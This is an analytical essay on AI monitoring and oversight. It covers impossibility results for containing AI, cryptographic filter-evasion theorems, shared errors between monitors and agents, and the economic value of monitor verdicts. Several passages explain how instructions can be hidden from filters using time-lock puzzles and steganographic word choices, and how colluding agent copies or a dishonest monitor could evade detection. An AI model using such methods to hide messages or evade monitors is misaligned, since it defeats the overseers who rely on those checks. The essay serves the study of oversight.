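They also have to agree on what counts as passing. An auditor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will almost certainly flag some of 10,000 transcripts even if none are bad, so the limit has to apply to a rate. Suppose the limit is that no more than 2 per cent of a company's transcripts can be bad. If the auditor catches 80 per cent of bad transcripts, a company fails when it gets more than 650 flags. A company whose true rate is 1 per cent can expect 575 flags and will almost always pass. But if the auditor's false-alarm rate on that company's records is 6 per cent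 rather than 5, the company can expect 674 flags and will fail about five times in six.

The system could show the company which transcripts it flagged while giving the regulator only the result. The company could then contest the verdict by showing the regulator a random selection of the flagged transcripts, though this would reveal a few dozen records. The company would also learn exactly what the auditor detects, which would help a dishonest company pass the next audit.

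## Why a short answer does not make the judgment easy

An auditor who tells a regulator only "pass" or "fail" still has to read everything. Fairly judging the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would take the same understanding whether the auditor then wrote one word or a thousand pages. Restricting a monitor's output doesn't shorten its input either, and the agent that produced the input may be more capable than the monitor.

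Some questions with one-bit answers are extremely hard. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theory-of-computing blog Computational Complexity, imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Asking only whether such a group exists reduces the answer to one bit, but answering still takes nearly as much work.

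The longer answer is also easier to check. Given 300 names, which take about 9,000 bits if Facebook has three billion users, a program can quickly look up all 44,850 pairs. Limiting the answer to one bit removes the names, so the program has nothing to look up.

### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no monitor can be right about every program. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The paper's argument has five steps.

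1. Assume that a program called Harm exists. Given any program and its input, Harm always finishes and correctly answers whether running that program would hurt people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and run T in isolation so that it can't affect anything outside.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run T on I, then do something that hurts people.
4. HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T stops. It therefore hurts people if T stops on I, and hurts nobody if T runs forever.
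5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

In a more direct version, an agent carries a copy of its monitor and asks it for a verdict on what the agent is about to do. The agent causes harm if the verdict is "safe" and stops if it is "unsafe", so the monitor is wrong either way. But if the monitor answers "unsafe", its mistake is to block a program that would have done nothing.

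To apply the proof to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions hurts people. They conclude that no single method can contain it in every case, but concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. The remaining error matters much more if one miss would be an irreversible catastrophe than if the monitor protects databases that have backups.

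CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, replies that engineers need to judge particular programs, not all possible ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the containment proof "but only for arbitrary programs". CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, though its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice.

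That suggestion doesn't help much with coding agents, which write and run programs. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence. Formal verification, which proves that software has a desired property, works for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, but they doubt that a system so restricted could deal with epidemics or poverty.

### What caution costs

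A monitor can get around the proof by answering "unsafe" whenever it is unsure. It can also judge a bounded action instead of everything an agent might ever do. If every program the agent launches must stop within a million steps, the monitor can first run each program on an isolated copy of the system and see what happens. The monitor always reaches an answer, because it blocks any program that is still running after a million steps.

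*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that every attempted solution to the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases. A monitor that always answers and never allows a harmful program must therefore block infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, someone could list them as exceptions, and the corrected monitor would solve the halting problem.

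Some of these harmless programs are tiny. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a *busy beaver*, a simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. One with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, so a million-step limit would block it. Another with six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, too many for any monitor to watch to the end.

Companies need their agents to run long or unfamiliar jobs, and a monitor that blocks every action it can't settle can block these too. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is bad on average, and each false alarm costs $50. If the monitor can't settle 2 per cent of the actions, it blocks 200 of them, at a daily cost of about $10,000. At best this prevents one bad action a day, so it is worthwhile only if letting a bad action through would cost more than $10,000. If the monitor can't settle 20 per cent, that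 figure rises to $100,000. The blocked actions probably also include some of the agent's most valuable work, because routine commands are the easiest to clear.

Even if each program is limited, an agent could spread a long computation over a thousand short programs by saving its progress in a file. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict what each program can leave for the next, which would block even more useful work.

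### Hiding instructions from a cheaper filter

Undecidability concerns what a monitor could do with unlimited time, but real monitors have to be quick. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on quick monitors. It considers a *filter*, such as a guard classifier, that runs outside a language model and rejects harmful prompts or answers. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models that no efficient filter can make safe.

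The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring a number *r* over and over, *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. Take *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77. The ten results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the work. They multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is so large that nobody is supposed to be able to factor it, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the previous result.

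An attacker makes a puzzle, uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful instruction, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the attacker replaces the random choices with the bits of the hidden message. For example, if a model has four equally likely next words, two bits pick one of them, so a message of 2,000 bits fits into 1,000 such choices. Because the encrypted message looks random, the prompt looks like any other text from the same source. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

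Answering "unsafe" when unsure doesn't help here. If a filter can't distinguish the loaded prompts from innocent ones, it blocks both at about the same rate, so blocking 30 per cent of the loaded prompts means blocking about 30 per cent of the innocent ones.

### What the filter theorem assumes

The theorem about prompts assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one, and that the filter can't see the model's internal workings. The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, to make the puzzle look random.

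The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), if the model runs for time *t*, the filter runs for *t* to the power ε, where ε is a fixed number below 1. If ε is one half and the model performs a trillion operations, the filter performs a million. A monitor with a tenth of the agent's computing power has far more than that, so this form of the theorem doesn't cover it, though a version with a stronger assumption about the puzzles might.

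Ball and colleagues also have to construct the model that solves the puzzles. They admit that its behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that an outside filter has to work for every model, so one exception is enough. That argument is fair if somebody promises a filter that works for every model. But a company may have one particular agent, which may never have been trained to look for puzzles in its prompts. For that company, the theorem shows only that it can't assume the filter alone makes the agent safe.

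A monitor that reads an agent's proposed actions is a filter on outputs. Ball and colleagues separately prove that such a filter can be unable to tell whether an output is harmful, even if it has more computing time than the model. In the proof, the harm depends on a puzzle hidden in the output, and solving it takes longer than either system can run. They also say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A command that deletes a live database is usually easier to judge, provided the monitor knows that the database is live.

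If the sender and the model collude by sharing a secret key, even a filter more powerful than the model cannot detect the hidden instructions in any practical amount of time. Two copies of one agent could use such a key to hide messages to each other in ordinary project notes.

The theorems leave several defences open. A monitor can read the model's internal activity, as PGuard does, and Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to models' weights. For prompts, a company can use a filter as powerful as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a guardrail as capable as the one Scientist AI's designers call for would still use the untrusted agent. A filter could also reword each prompt to scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if the hidden message can survive the rewording, but no known scheme for hiding messages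 survives every possible edit.

### The complexity results of autumn 2026

Because these theorems rest on the difficulty of certain computations, faster algorithms could undermine them. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

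2^(n log log n / √(log n)),

where *n* is the number of variables. If the hidden constants were 1 and the logarithms base 2, this would only match trying every combination for a formula with 65,536 variables. It would halve the exponent only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers people already use.

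The filter theorems need P and NP to be different, because one-way functions can't exist if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They don't assume the exponential time hypothesis. Whether P and NP differ is still an open question. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that even a proof that they are equal would matter in practice only if the resulting algorithms were fast enough.

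The puzzles themselves are a more immediate concern. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, but said that the post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, don't share these weaknesses. Those standards will replace older systems such as RSA, which relies on the same kind of number *n* as the best-known time-lock puzzle. If anyone could factor *n* quickly, a filter could use the attacker's shortcut and read the hidden instruction.

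Other time-lock puzzles rely on lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without that structure. Separately, the cryptographer Nigel Smart prompted ChatGPT to write an exposition, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which applies the method behind the October result to structured lattices and derives a conditional attack that is far from practical.

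The filter theorems therefore still hold, though perhaps not with the most familiar time-lock puzzle. If every time-lock puzzle failed, the proof of the theorem about prompts would no longer work, but this wouldn't show that good filters exist.

### Checking and producing

People who expect a weaker monitor to supervise a stronger agent often argue that checking work is easier than producing it. The list of 300 friends is a clear case. Mathematical proofs are another, if the author writes them for a *proof assistant*, a program that verifies every step. But these proofs are easier to check because the author does more work. Sarma and Hay explain that the author has to derive everything from formal axioms, which is often harder than doing the mathematics on paper.

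That extra work can be surprisingly large. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes a statement so obvious that he left it out of an earlier proof, yet very complicated to formalise in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. But AI is quickly reducing the work involved. Fortnow wrote the post to explain why one of OpenAI's results had no Lean proof, then added a note that OpenAI had since released one.

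Without a formal version, even experts can find a proof too hard to check. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that he gave up on fully understanding some famous results and trusted the authors and other readers. Such trust gets harder as the number of proofs grows. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night, solving 372 major open problems.

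A company could also ask its coding agent for a formal proof. Before deleting "orders_old", the agent might prove that its script changes no other table, and a small trusted program could check the proof and return one bit. That bit would be more reliable than a language model's opinion. But the proof can't show whether the accounts department still uses the table, because that fact isn't in the code.

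Testing a program takes less work than proving it correct, but gives weaker evidence. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a million random tests cover about one in 18 trillion of them. Those tests will catch most careless mistakes, but almost certainly not a flaw designed to appear for a single input. An agent could hide such a flaw at any input, so the monitor has to rule it out for all of them.

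"Safe" is usually harder to establish than "unsafe". A monitor that finds a danger can point to the line of code that causes it, just as anyone who finds 300 mutual friends can list them. There is generally no equally short proof that no danger exists, or that no such group of friends exists. Slow consequences are also hard to judge, because the evidence may not exist yet when the monitor has to answer. If Ball and colleagues' business plan gradually drives away one kind of client, the company may need a year of sales figures to notice.

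### Shared errors

A monitor capable enough to judge an action may still miss the problem because it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent thinks "orders_old" is abandoned because of its name, a second copy of the same model may well agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes and how this affects their judgments of one another.

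Their measure builds on an older one called *error consistency*:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions if their errors were independent, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

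For a monitor, that number matters as much as accuracy. Suppose an agent and its monitor are each right on 90 per cent of actions.

| Error consistency | Both wrong | Share of the agent's mistakes that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, so a company that tested it alone wouldn't see the difference.

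Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, instead counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, not only their top choice. As with *k*, zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

One study tested whether judges favour similar models by giving 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in two forms. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. In the other form, the models wrote their own answers, and nine judge models gave each answer a one-bit verdict, right or wrong, without seeing the correct answer.

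All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the better judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent.

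Earlier studies found that models favour their own outputs, so some leaderboard makers leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues' result suggests that using a different model as the judge isn't enough if it makes mistakes similar to those of the model it judges. A monitor with its own aims might also favour the system it judges for reasons unrelated to similarity.

Using a monitor from another developer may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and an early analysis suggested that changing the models' basic architecture might not reverse it.

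These are correlations, and they come from questions with known answers, not from records of agents at work. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the larger judges showed less favouritism once accuracy was taken into account, so a current monitor may be fairer than these figures suggest. Even a fair monitor could still miss the agent's errors if it would have made the same ones itself.

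Similarity also matters when one model is trained on another's labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the student improved more when it differed more from its teacher. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. A company that trains its monitor on another model's verdicts therefore has a reason to pick a teacher whose weaknesses differ from the monitor's.

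The best monitor for a particular agent may not be the most accurate one. In the example above, a monitor that is right 80 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the agent's, catches 80 per cent of the agent's mistakes. One that is right 90 per cent of the time with a *k* of 0.5 catches 45 per cent. But the less accurate monitor wrongly flags 20 per cent of the agent's good actions, compared with 5 per cent for the other. To choose between them, a company has to test both on actions that this agent got wrong, then weigh the extra catches against the extra false alarms.

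## Whether monitoring is the best use of a few bits

Weighing a monitor's extra catches against its extra false alarms assigns a value to its verdicts. The same method can assign a value to any other short answer, so we can test the claim that few-bit oracles are most valuable, and least risky, when they judge other AI systems.

### What a verdict is worth

The value of a verdict is the expected result of deciding with it, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits this definition to Janina Hosiasson, who published it in 1931, and to Frank Ramsey, David Blackwell and I. J. Good, who each reached it independently. By this definition, a weather forecast has no value to someone who will take an umbrella regardless.

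Suppose each action an agent proposes earns a company $100 if it is harmless and costs $1,000,000 if it is harmful, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Running every action brings in, on average,

0.9999 × 100 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = −0.01,

so the company might as well leave the agent switched off, which brings in nothing. Now suppose it has a monitor with an 80 per cent catch rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and runs only what the monitor allows. The average becomes

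0.9999 × 0.99 × 100 − 0.0001 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 ≈ 79.

Each verdict is worth $79, compared with $100 for a perfect monitor's verdict. It carries about 0.081 bits, of which only about 0.0005 concern whether the action is harmful. The rest is noise from false alarms.

This example is favorable to monitoring, because a verdict is most useful when the options would otherwise seem about equally good. The same monitor is much less useful if the harm is more or less severe than in this example.

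| Cost of a harmful action | Best decision without a monitor | Average result without it | Average result with it | Value of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Run everything | $99 | $99, by ignoring the flags | $0 |
| $100,000 | Run everything | $90 | $97 | $7 |
| $1,000,000 | Toss-up | $0 | $79 | $79 |
| $4,000,000 | Run nothing | $0 | $19 | $19 |
| $10,000,000 | Run nothing | $0 | $0, by still running nothing | $0 |

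If a harmful action costs less than about $12,500, the company is better off ignoring the flags, since more than 99 per cent of them are wrong. If a harmful action costs more than about $4.95 million, even an action the monitor allows is too risky to run.

The value also depends on what happens after a flag. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, analyse monitors that predict whether an agent will fail at its task and, if so, restart it from the beginning. The change in the success rate is

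G = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p),

where *q* is the chance that the agent succeeds if left alone, *p* is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, τ is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, and φ is the share of successful runs that it flags by mistake. With *q* at one half, τ at 0.9 and φ at 0.1, the monitor is right 90 per cent of the time and G is 0.5*p* − 0.05. If fresh attempts never succeed, the monitor lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 80 per cent of the time, it raises the rate by 35. Similarly, a false alarm costs a company much less than $100 if the agent can usually find another way to do the job.

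The monitor's value depends just as much on what it replaces. Anthropic says that auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate is a substantial improvement for users who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. Its testers were not careful. They stopped about 17 per cent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, for an overall rate of 13.6 per cent. In the $1,000,000 example, an action is worth about $14 if the reviewers are free, catch harmful actions at that overall rate and never raise a false alarm. It is worth about $89 with a monitor that has an 89 per cent catch rate and a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate. But a reviewer who catches 95 per cent and charges $5 per action makes it worth $90, so the company would gain nothing by replacing that person with the monitor.

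### The cost of misplaced trust

Return to the row in which a harmful action costs $4,000,000. Running everything would lose $300 per action, so without a monitor the company runs nothing. With the 80 per cent monitor, acting seems to be worth $19. But suppose the monitor actually allows every harmful action, while still blocking 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The average result is then

0.9999 × 0.99 × 100 − 0.0001 × 4,000,000 ≈ −301.

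The monitor's output is no larger than before, but the company loses $301 per action because it trusted the monitor enough to run actions it would otherwise have refused. When harm costs $1,000,000, the company loses only about $1 per action from the same failure, because running every action was already about as good as refusing every action.

Even an honest monitor turns the $19 gain into a loss if its catch rate is below about 75 per cent. The expected gain also disappears if the monitor is probably as good as it seems but has a 6 per cent chance of allowing every harmful action.

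This is consistent with the well-known theorem, which Pettigrew explains, that getting free information before you decide never leaves you worse off in expectation. That expectation uses the decision-maker's own probabilities. A company that believes in the 80 per cent catch rate is right to expect $19 given that belief, but it loses $301 because the belief is false.

Even people with accurate beliefs about a monitor may make worse decisions with it if they can also look into cases themselves. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), a person receives AI advice of known reliability and then chooses how much further evidence to pay for. If the world can be in only two states, such as "harmful" and "harmless", the advice never makes the final decisions worse on average, but with three states it can. The paper's example is a treatment that helps severely ill patients a lot and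 low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have led to a better choice. Engineers who have to tell harmless actions from recoverable mistakes and irreversible ones also face three states, so even a well-understood flag could sometimes leave them worse off.

The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't react to your being informed. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* disputes the common belief that free information can never hurt. Strategic settings are one place where that belief fails, because another player may respond to the fact that you are informed. An agent, for example, may behave differently once it knows about the monitor.

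Companies can be badly wrong about a monitor's catch rate. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the monitors in three coding products on routine jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. Claude Code's monitor approved 54 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, Qwen Code's approved 80 per cent, and OpenAI's Codex approved 93 per cent. Claude Code's also blocked 37 per cent of the permitted actions. If those two rates applied to the $4,000,000 example, the company would lose about $153 per action. The samples were small (24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code), and deleting a colleague's old test file is not a disaster, but 54 per cent is much higher than the 17 per cent in Anthropic's own tests.

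Most of these misses happened because the monitor had not been told the rule. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked for old files to be deleted without mentioning that only the user's own files could be deleted. A stronger model can't reliably guess such a rule. Codex's monitor missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the rule, Claude Code's monitor missed 8 per cent of the actions in this group and blocked 2 per cent of permitted ones. At those rates, the $4,000,000 action would be worth about $65.

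The same sentence also made the monitor less necessary. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. In this experiment, a few words from the user to the agent were more useful than any verdict, and they carried none of the risks of an oracle's answer.

### Other questions for an oracle

One entrant in the 2019 oracle contest generalized Stuart Armstrong's rule about checkable answers, proposing that oracles be used where the true answer is profitable and easy to check, and where no human will ever read it. The entrant's example was guessing the lost passwords of Bitcoin wallets. A wallet either opens or stays shut, so a wrong guess does no damage. A verdict on another AI usually doesn't meet these conditions, so it is worth comparing with other short answers.

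**Picking a stock.** Suppose a fund puts $1,000,000 into one of eleven shares for a week, and an honest oracle's choice beats the average by 2 per cent. The answer is worth $20,000 and takes 3.5 bits, which is nearly $6,000 per bit. Even in its best row, the monitor is worth only about $970 per bit. Monitoring makes up for this in volume, since 10,000 verdicts a day at $79 each are worth $790,000. Share prices at the end of the week also show how good the oracle's choice was. But if investors hear of the choice and buy the share, they can make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions of this kind the worst ones for a short-answer oracle, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. A small fund largely avoids this problem if it keeps the choice to itself.

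**Choosing a research project.** Armstrong's example for the contest was choosing one of a million AI safety projects to fund, which takes about 20 bits. A good choice could be worth a great deal, but comparing it with a randomly chosen rival means funding a second project and waiting a year. The oracle also decides what people will work on, so it could pick a project that easily beats its rival and produces something dangerous. A monitor that can only veto can't start anything.

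A few-bit oracle could tell us whether a theorem is provable. Its answer can't change whether the theorem is provable, and a wrong answer seldom hurts anybody directly. But a bare "yes" can't be checked, and it is less useful now that AI systems write whole proofs. One contest entrant suggested having the oracle supply a formal proof for a program to check. Armstrong replied that a correct proof can easily contain a hidden message, because its author can add unnecessary steps. A checker that shows people only the word "valid" would solve this problem, as long as nobody reads the proof.

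An oracle could help predict whether a treatment works. Suppose one candidate treatment in ten works, a working one is worth $150 million, and a trial costs $20 million. Testing every candidate would lose an average of $5 million per trial, so without an oracle nobody runs the trials. Now suppose an oracle says "yes" to 80 per cent of the treatments that work and 10 per cent of those that don't, and only treatments that get a "yes" are tested. Each question is then worth $8.6 million on average, and the answer carries about two thirds of a bit. If the oracle says "yes" equally often but only to useless treatments, the average loss is $3.4 million per question, but the trials show that the treatments don't work before they reach the wider public.

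| Question | Value of a good answer | Checking it | Can answering change the truth? | Linked answers | Default without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action harmful? | Up to about $100 in the example, many times a day | Hard after a block, and after harm that nobody notices | Yes, unless the question is about an unmonitored run | Up to millions | Don't run it |
| Which share will do best? | Grows with the sum invested | Automatic, within a week | Yes, if others hear of it | One a week | Hold a broad mix |
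| Which project should we fund? | Possibly very large | A year and a second project | Yes, since funding makes it happen | Few | Let a panel choose |
| Is this theorem provable? | Usually small without the proof | Easy with a formal proof | No | Few | Leave it open |
| Does this treatment work? | Very large | A trial | Hardly, if a trial follows | Few | Use the existing treatment |

Price per bit is a poor way to choose between these uses, because the dollar amounts depend on how large I assume the investment or the drug's market to be. It is fairer to compare the gain from an honest oracle with the loss from one that has fooled its users. For the treatment, the gain is $8.6 million and the loss is $3.4 million. For the monitor, the gain is $79 and the loss is $1 when harm costs $1,000,000, but the gain is $19 and the loss is $301 when harm costs $4,000,000. Monitoring is therefore the best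 bet in the table's first row when the company could almost have afforded to run the actions anyway, and a very bad one when the monitor is the only reason to run them.

### For and against monitoring

Monitoring's great advantage is that nobody has to invent a question or a list of answers, because the decisions already exist. Each of thousands of proposed actions must either run or not run. Some would do serious damage. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Blocking one such action may justify many false alarms.

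Letting agents work undisturbed may bring even larger gains. Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users completed about 25 per cent more code changes. But the most active developers may have been the most likely to adopt it, so the monitor probably didn't cause the whole increase.

Anthropic argues that a monitor doesn't have to be perfect to be valuable. I think that is right for most of what coding agents do, because declining to run a command is usually a safe default. The stock picker and the project chooser have less natural safe defaults, since the money has to go somewhere.

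Most of the objections concern how anyone would find out that the monitor is bad. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI had monitored its own coding agents for five months, across tens of millions of sessions, without an alert at the highest level of severity. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, which is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. A monitor that could not detect careful scheming would also have raised no alerts at the highest level.

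A wrong "yes" about a treatment leads to a failed trial, and a wrong stock pick leads to a loss within the week. But a wrong "allow" may go unnoticed, for instance if the allowed action copies a password that an intruder uses months later. If the oracle blocks an action, the outcome never occurs, so nobody can use it to check the decision.

Even when people examine an action, they may disagree about its risk. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had reviewers label the risk of 125 agent actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So, unlike with share prices or formal proofs, there was no single correct label to score a monitor against. The same study found that sending every risky-looking action to a tired human made the outcome less safe than sending fewer.

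Direct evidence on the value of verdicts is also thin. Jain and Vedam examined 130 recorded runs of a coding agent to see whether restarting or continuing was better at various points. Their cautious test could not settle any of the 103 comparisons for which they had data. An apparent gain of 2.29 percentage points from early restarts came from one failed run on one task, and the same rule lowered a second model's success rate by 42 points. The study used simple timed restarts and only five runs per task, so the results provide little evidence about a good monitor. But success and failure are common and easy to verify in these tasks, so a company trying to measure the value of preventing a one-in-10,000 disaster would need far more data.

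### Answers that point somewhere

The two winning short-answer ideas in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* suggest a way to keep much of the value and still find out about mistakes. Both oracles point to something people can examine, instead of answering "safe". Wei Dai's crime predictor names a place on Earth and where to look there, such as a basement, and its reward depends on how serious any crime investigators find is. William_S's plan critic picks one line of criticism from a list. People then spend equal time on that one and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful.

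Wei Dai also proposed an oracle that finds software bugs by naming a location in the code and a type of bug. For a million lines of code and four types of bug, the answer takes about 22 bits. Experts then search that location and lose an hour if they find nothing.

A company could ask the same kind of question about its agents: "Which of today's 10,000 allowed actions should an engineer read first?" The answer takes 13.3 bits and comes too late to stop anything, so it can't replace the veto, but it does provide a check on the monitor. Suppose one action a day is harmful, and a separate auditor picks it out half the time when the monitor has allowed it. Over ten days, the engineer should find about one harmful action with the 80 per cent monitor and about five with a monitor that allows everything harmful. The chance of finding five or more in that time with the 80 per cent monitor is only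 about 0.16 per cent.

Ten days of this would cost the company about $30 million if each harmful action costs $4 million, but only about $100,000 if each costs $1 million. A new monitor should therefore start on work that the company would almost be willing to run without one. That will expose a monitor that is bad at its job, but a dishonest one could still behave well until the stakes are high enough.
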